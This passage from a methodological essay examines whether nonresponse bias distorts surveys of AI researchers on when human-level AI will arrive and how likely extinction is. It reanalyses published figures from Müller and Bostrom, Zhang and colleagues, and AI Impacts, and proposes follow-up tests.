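| Philosophy conference | 50% | 2048 | 2092 | 2083 or 2103 |
| Philosophy conference | 90% | 2080 | 2247 | 2245 or 2249 |

One person can't have given both 2083 and 2103, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

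Müller and Bostrom say that they found no support for the worry that nonresponders expect HLMI later, but that the sample is too small for confident judgment. The sample size matters more. The two highly cited authors gave an average date of 2025, so both must have named a date before 2050. But even if three-quarters of the nonresponders in that group expected HLMI after 2050, two chosen at random would both give earlier dates about 6% of the time. The two also weren't a random sample, since they were the ones who answered under pressure. Müller and Bostrom don't report what the three thought about the risk of catastrophe.

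Their main results contain a stronger hint about risk. The groups that answered most readily were also the most worried:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Philosophy conference | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

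The published mean for all participants is 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%. The difference in response rates may reflect familiarity rather than worry, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences and the participants knew them. Either way, the overall figure is too high for the people invited. AI Impacts' surveys are less exposed to this problem because AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in large venues, few of whom would know the team.

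### People whose earlier answers were on file

Unlike most nonresponders, the 2016 responders who did not answer the 2019 invitation from Zhang and colleagues had already given their opinions in the earlier survey. We can therefore compare their earlier opinions directly with those of responders, instead of comparing traits.

| Opinion in 2016 | People who answered again | Everyone in the 2016 survey |
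|---|---|---|
| Date for a 50% chance of HLMI | 2062 | 2058 |
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | 31% | 38% |
| Average score for HLMI's long-run effects | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The first two rows cover the 49 people whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues could match between the two surveys. These people had expected HLMI four years later than the whole group. If people who expect HLMI soon were keener to answer, we would see the opposite. But a four-year difference could easily be due to chance. When the same 49 people gave new forecasts in 2019, their combined date moved by 14 years, to 2076, and even that change was not statistically significant. The shortage of people who had studied in Asia could also explain the later date, since people who studied there tend to expect HLMI sooner.

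The last row bears more directly on risk. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's probabilities for the five long-run outcomes into a score from −2 (certain to be extremely bad) to 2 (certain to be extremely good). The 68 people who answered this question in both years averaged 0.478 in 2016, while everyone who answered it that year averaged 0.515. The sample sizes imply that those who did not answer it again averaged about 0.52 in 2016.

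People who answered again were therefore a little more pessimistic, by about 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.33 more pessimistic to 0.20 more optimistic. This is far more informative than finding that responders and nonresponders match on a trait that barely correlates with attitudes, since their attitudes could still differ by more than one standard deviation. If pessimists had been twice as likely as optimists to answer again, the gap would have been roughly 0.35 to 0.4, just outside the interval. If they had been 1.4 times as likely, which is enough to matter for the 2023 median, the gap would have been about 0.2, well within the interval.

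The score is an imperfect measure of worry because someone who gives 50% to each extreme gets 0, the same as someone certain that the effects will be neutral. Comparing only the probabilities for the extremely bad outcome would avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have published that comparison.

A bigger limitation is that all these people had answered a survey in 2016, so anyone who refuses such surveys on principle was already missing. The comparison shows which people answer again after answering once, and researchers who never answer could be quite different. Some people may also have changed their minds between 2016 and 2019.

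AI Impacts could repeat the exercise with more people if it can still link answers to invitations. If 1,000 of the 2023 responders received an invitation in 2024 and 300 of them answered, the standard error of the attitude gap would be about 0.07, half that of the 2019 comparison.

### Did people leave when they saw the questions?

Almost everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts argues that it would therefore be surprising if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, since many others should then have quit on reaching those questions.

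The argument has some force, because most people who opened the survey knew little about its contents. But ignoring the invitation is a different decision from quitting partway, and someone could easily do the first and not the second. A researcher who ignores the email loses only the chance of $50. One who reaches an irritating question ten minutes into a 16-minute survey has already done most of the work, and presumably has to finish to be paid.

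Low dropout doesn't show that participants were comfortable with the subject, because people can dislike the questions and still answer them. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, telling Scientific American that it "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction".

The same reasoning also calls for caution about the 2022 survey, which had much higher dropout. That year, 48% of those who answered the question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but 179 participants didn't answer it. If only one in fifteen of them would have given 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 38%, the same as in 2023. That assumption is extreme, and opinions may have changed between the two years, but the apparent fall in concern could partly reflect who finished the survey.

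The 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but left without answering anything, 15% of the 3,270 who opened it, are a more direct concern, though there are too few of them to change the results much. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, including them would lower the share giving it at least 10% from 38% to 32%. The median would still be 5% as long as about 30 of the 492 would have given 5% or more.

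In 2022, AI Impacts also sent survey invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about extinction, and some with no logo. The response rates before reminders were similar, at 8% to 9%. If MIRI's name strongly attracted worried researchers or repelled others, the rate should have changed, unless the two effects cancelled out. Comparing the answers given under each logo would show whether they did. Grace, who ran the test, says it was not a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation also varied.

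### Refusals for reasons of opinion

Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the survey, told Scientific American that he liked some of the questions. But he objected that several of them asked participants to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, and that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of risks. Dreyfus had similarly complained a decade earlier that merely formulating such a questionnaire was biased.

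Dreyfus and Dietterich show that such refusals happen but not how common they are. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link to its emails that let people say why they didn't want to take part. Of the tens of thousands of researchers it had invited, 12 used the link. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. One feared that it would support calls to slow AI progress, and the other feared that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems".

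AI Impacts says this could suggest that about 10% of nonresponders refuse because of their opinions, though it thinks the true figure is lower. Two out of 12 is 17%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 48%, and people who explain a refusal are not very typical of those who ignore an email. The other reasons can be misleading too. Grace points out that someone who says they have no time might have made time if they had been more concerned about AI.

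AI Impacts adds that even a figure of 10% would have only a small effect, and the 2023 results support this for the median. Suppose that 10% of nonresponders refused because of their opinions, that all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and that the other nonresponders think like the responders. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. But the median would drop below 5% if such people made up more than about 16% of nonresponders, and the poll's raw figure is 17%.

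There is also some bias at the other end. AI Impacts thinks researchers who work on reducing existential risk are probably more likely to take part. Many of them know about the survey, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited.

### Many responders were sceptical

Many of the other answers in the 2023 survey expressed less concern than we would expect if worried researchers had dominated it. Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and only 16% said "not much" or "hardly at all". Participants were divided about the pace of progress. About 38% said that faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said slower progress would.

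Other answers point the other way, such as the 70% of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Still, many researchers who think the public's fears are mistaken did respond, so it is hard to believe that the survey reached only one camp. Their responses can't show whether the survey represented each camp in proportion, because we don't know how many nonresponders would have agreed with them.

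### Does the result depend on people interested in the subject?

The 2023 survey asked how much thought participants had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option described as having a particular interest in the topic. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a large proportion of participants saw the future of AI as an ideological issue.

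The figure doesn't show whether such people were overrepresented. If they made up 5% of everyone invited, they were about twice as likely as others to respond. But the figure does limit how much they could have skewed the results. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would leave 53% of the remaining participants at 5% or more, so the median would not change. The share giving at least 10% could fall from 38% to 31%.

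In a stricter test, AI Impacts looked only at participants who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, the same as for the whole group. These participants are unlikely to have responded out of worry about the subject, and most of them probably hadn't heard of earlier editions of the survey, so this is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the 5% median.

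The test is much weaker evidence about means and about the share of people giving high probabilities. Among participants who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", the median probability given for extinction was 9%. If these people were overrepresented, the published means and the shares giving high probabilities are too high, even though the overall median may be right.

If the most pessimistic researchers were more likely to respond, this would distort the mean much more than the median. One in ten participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Suppose these participants gave an average of 40% and were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Correcting for this would lower the overall mean from 9% to about 7.4%, a fall of nearly a fifth. The share giving at least 5% would fall only from 58% to 56%, so the median would not change.

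AI Impacts' test also can't rule out that unworried people stayed away, because it only removes participants who may have responded because they were worried. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly may have given it little thought, and may ignore a survey about the future of AI for the same reason. Participants who had thought little about the subject would then be more worried than nonresponders who had also thought little about it.

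### A table that cannot be right

One table in the 2023 paper seems to show that interest in the subject matters enormously. According to this table, 71% of participants who had thought a lot about it gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If that were true, even a modest surplus of interested people would badly distort the results. But these figures conflict with the medians in another table in the same appendix:

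| | Had thought less | Had thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Gave an extremely good outcome more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |

If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. If the two tables divide participants in the same way, the figures for extremely good outcomes are impossible in both columns.

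The 71% and 34% also conflict with the overall result. The table lists 1,113 people who had thought more about the subject and 621 who had thought less, so by those percentages about 1,000 of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey put it at 10% or more. That would leave around 30 of the roughly 970 participants who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, or 3%, which is not believable.

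Swapping the columns would fix the figures for extremely good outcomes, but not the 71%. Perhaps someone also mistakenly recorded the share giving 10% or less, in which case the correct figure would be 29%. The team has published its anonymised data, so anyone could recompute the table. Until someone does, it is safer to ignore the table. The medians of 9% and 5% for extinction still suggest that people who had thought more were more worried, but the difference is much smaller than the one in the table.

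### What would tell us more?

Without contacting anyone again, the 2023 team could compare early responders with those who answered only after several reminders. The late responders came close to being nonresponders, so if worry made people keener to answer, they should be less worried than the early ones. There are probably enough late responders for this comparison. In 2022, the response rate was 8% to 9% before reminders and 17% after them, so about half of the responders needed a reminder. If the same was true in 2023, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points in the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Finding no gap would be only mildly reassuring, because people who need several reminders can still differ from people who never answer, as they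 did on volunteering in Pew's telephone surveys.

The payment test offers a cleaner comparison, because the team formed the paid and unpaid groups at random. Any difference between their answers, apart from chance, must come from the extra people whom the money persuaded. If payment put nobody off, the average opinion of those people is:

**persuaded people's mean = (paid rate × paid mean − unpaid rate × unpaid mean) / (paid rate − unpaid rate)**

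Suppose that 15% of the paid group answered and 38% of them were worried, while 10% of the unpaid group answered and 42% of them were worried. Among the people persuaded by the money, 30% would be worried ((15 × 38 − 10 × 42) / 5). With only about 1,000 people invited in each group, the margin of error would be around 30 points either way. Offering payment to a random half of the whole invitation list would reduce it to about 10 points. The team would also have to exclude anyone in the unpaid group who answered after payment was offered to everyone.

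A small, intensive follow-up would reach nonresponders whom other methods miss. Müller and Bostrom took a sound approach but chose only 28 people. A team could instead draw 300 at random, write to each personally, ask a single question about extinction and pay $200 for an answer. If half replied, the payments would total $30,000, and the team would know the share of worried people among those 150 to within about eight points. The views of the other 150 would still be unknown, so if 30% of those who replied were worried, the share for all 300 could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. That range is still much narrower than 0% to 100%. AI Impacts itself suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

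Public statements can indicate the attitudes of even those researchers who never reply. In 2023, before the survey, many AI researchers signed one or both of two open letters, one calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and the other warning of extinction from AI. The survey team could match the signatures against its invitation list and compare the response rates of signers and nonsigners. Because the team knows which invitees responded, it could use the whole list rather than a sample.

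Even a small number of signers would be informative. If 1% of the people invited had signed, there would be about 185 signers, and about 28 of them would respond at the normal rate of 15%. If signers were twice as likely as others to respond, about 55 would do so, far more than chance could explain. If they were 1.4 times as likely, about 39 would respond, and the team would have a roughly 60% chance of finding a significant difference.

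People outside the team could roughly compare how often survey participants and other researchers who published at the six venues signed the letters. The preprint by Grace and colleagues lists many participants who agreed to be thanked publicly, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed both letters, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the organisation behind the extinction statement. The comparison would need to use the full list, since two names are not evidence about the other participants. Even then, the result should be read with caution, because people who agree to be named may also be more willing to sign letters.

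Signing a letter and answering a survey both appeal to people who like to make their views known, so a surplus of signers among responders could reflect that habit instead of worry about AI. The team could check whether signers of an open letter on an unrelated subject, such as academic publishing, were as likely to respond as signers of the AI letter. If they were, worry would probably not be the explanation.

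The team could also check whether each responder and nonresponder has written papers on AI safety, though these indicate a researcher's specialty more reliably than their opinion. Evidence of the opposite attitude is harder to find, because few researchers who think extinction is a silly worry have signed a statement saying so. These methods would therefore be better at detecting too many worried researchers among the responders than too few dismissive ones.
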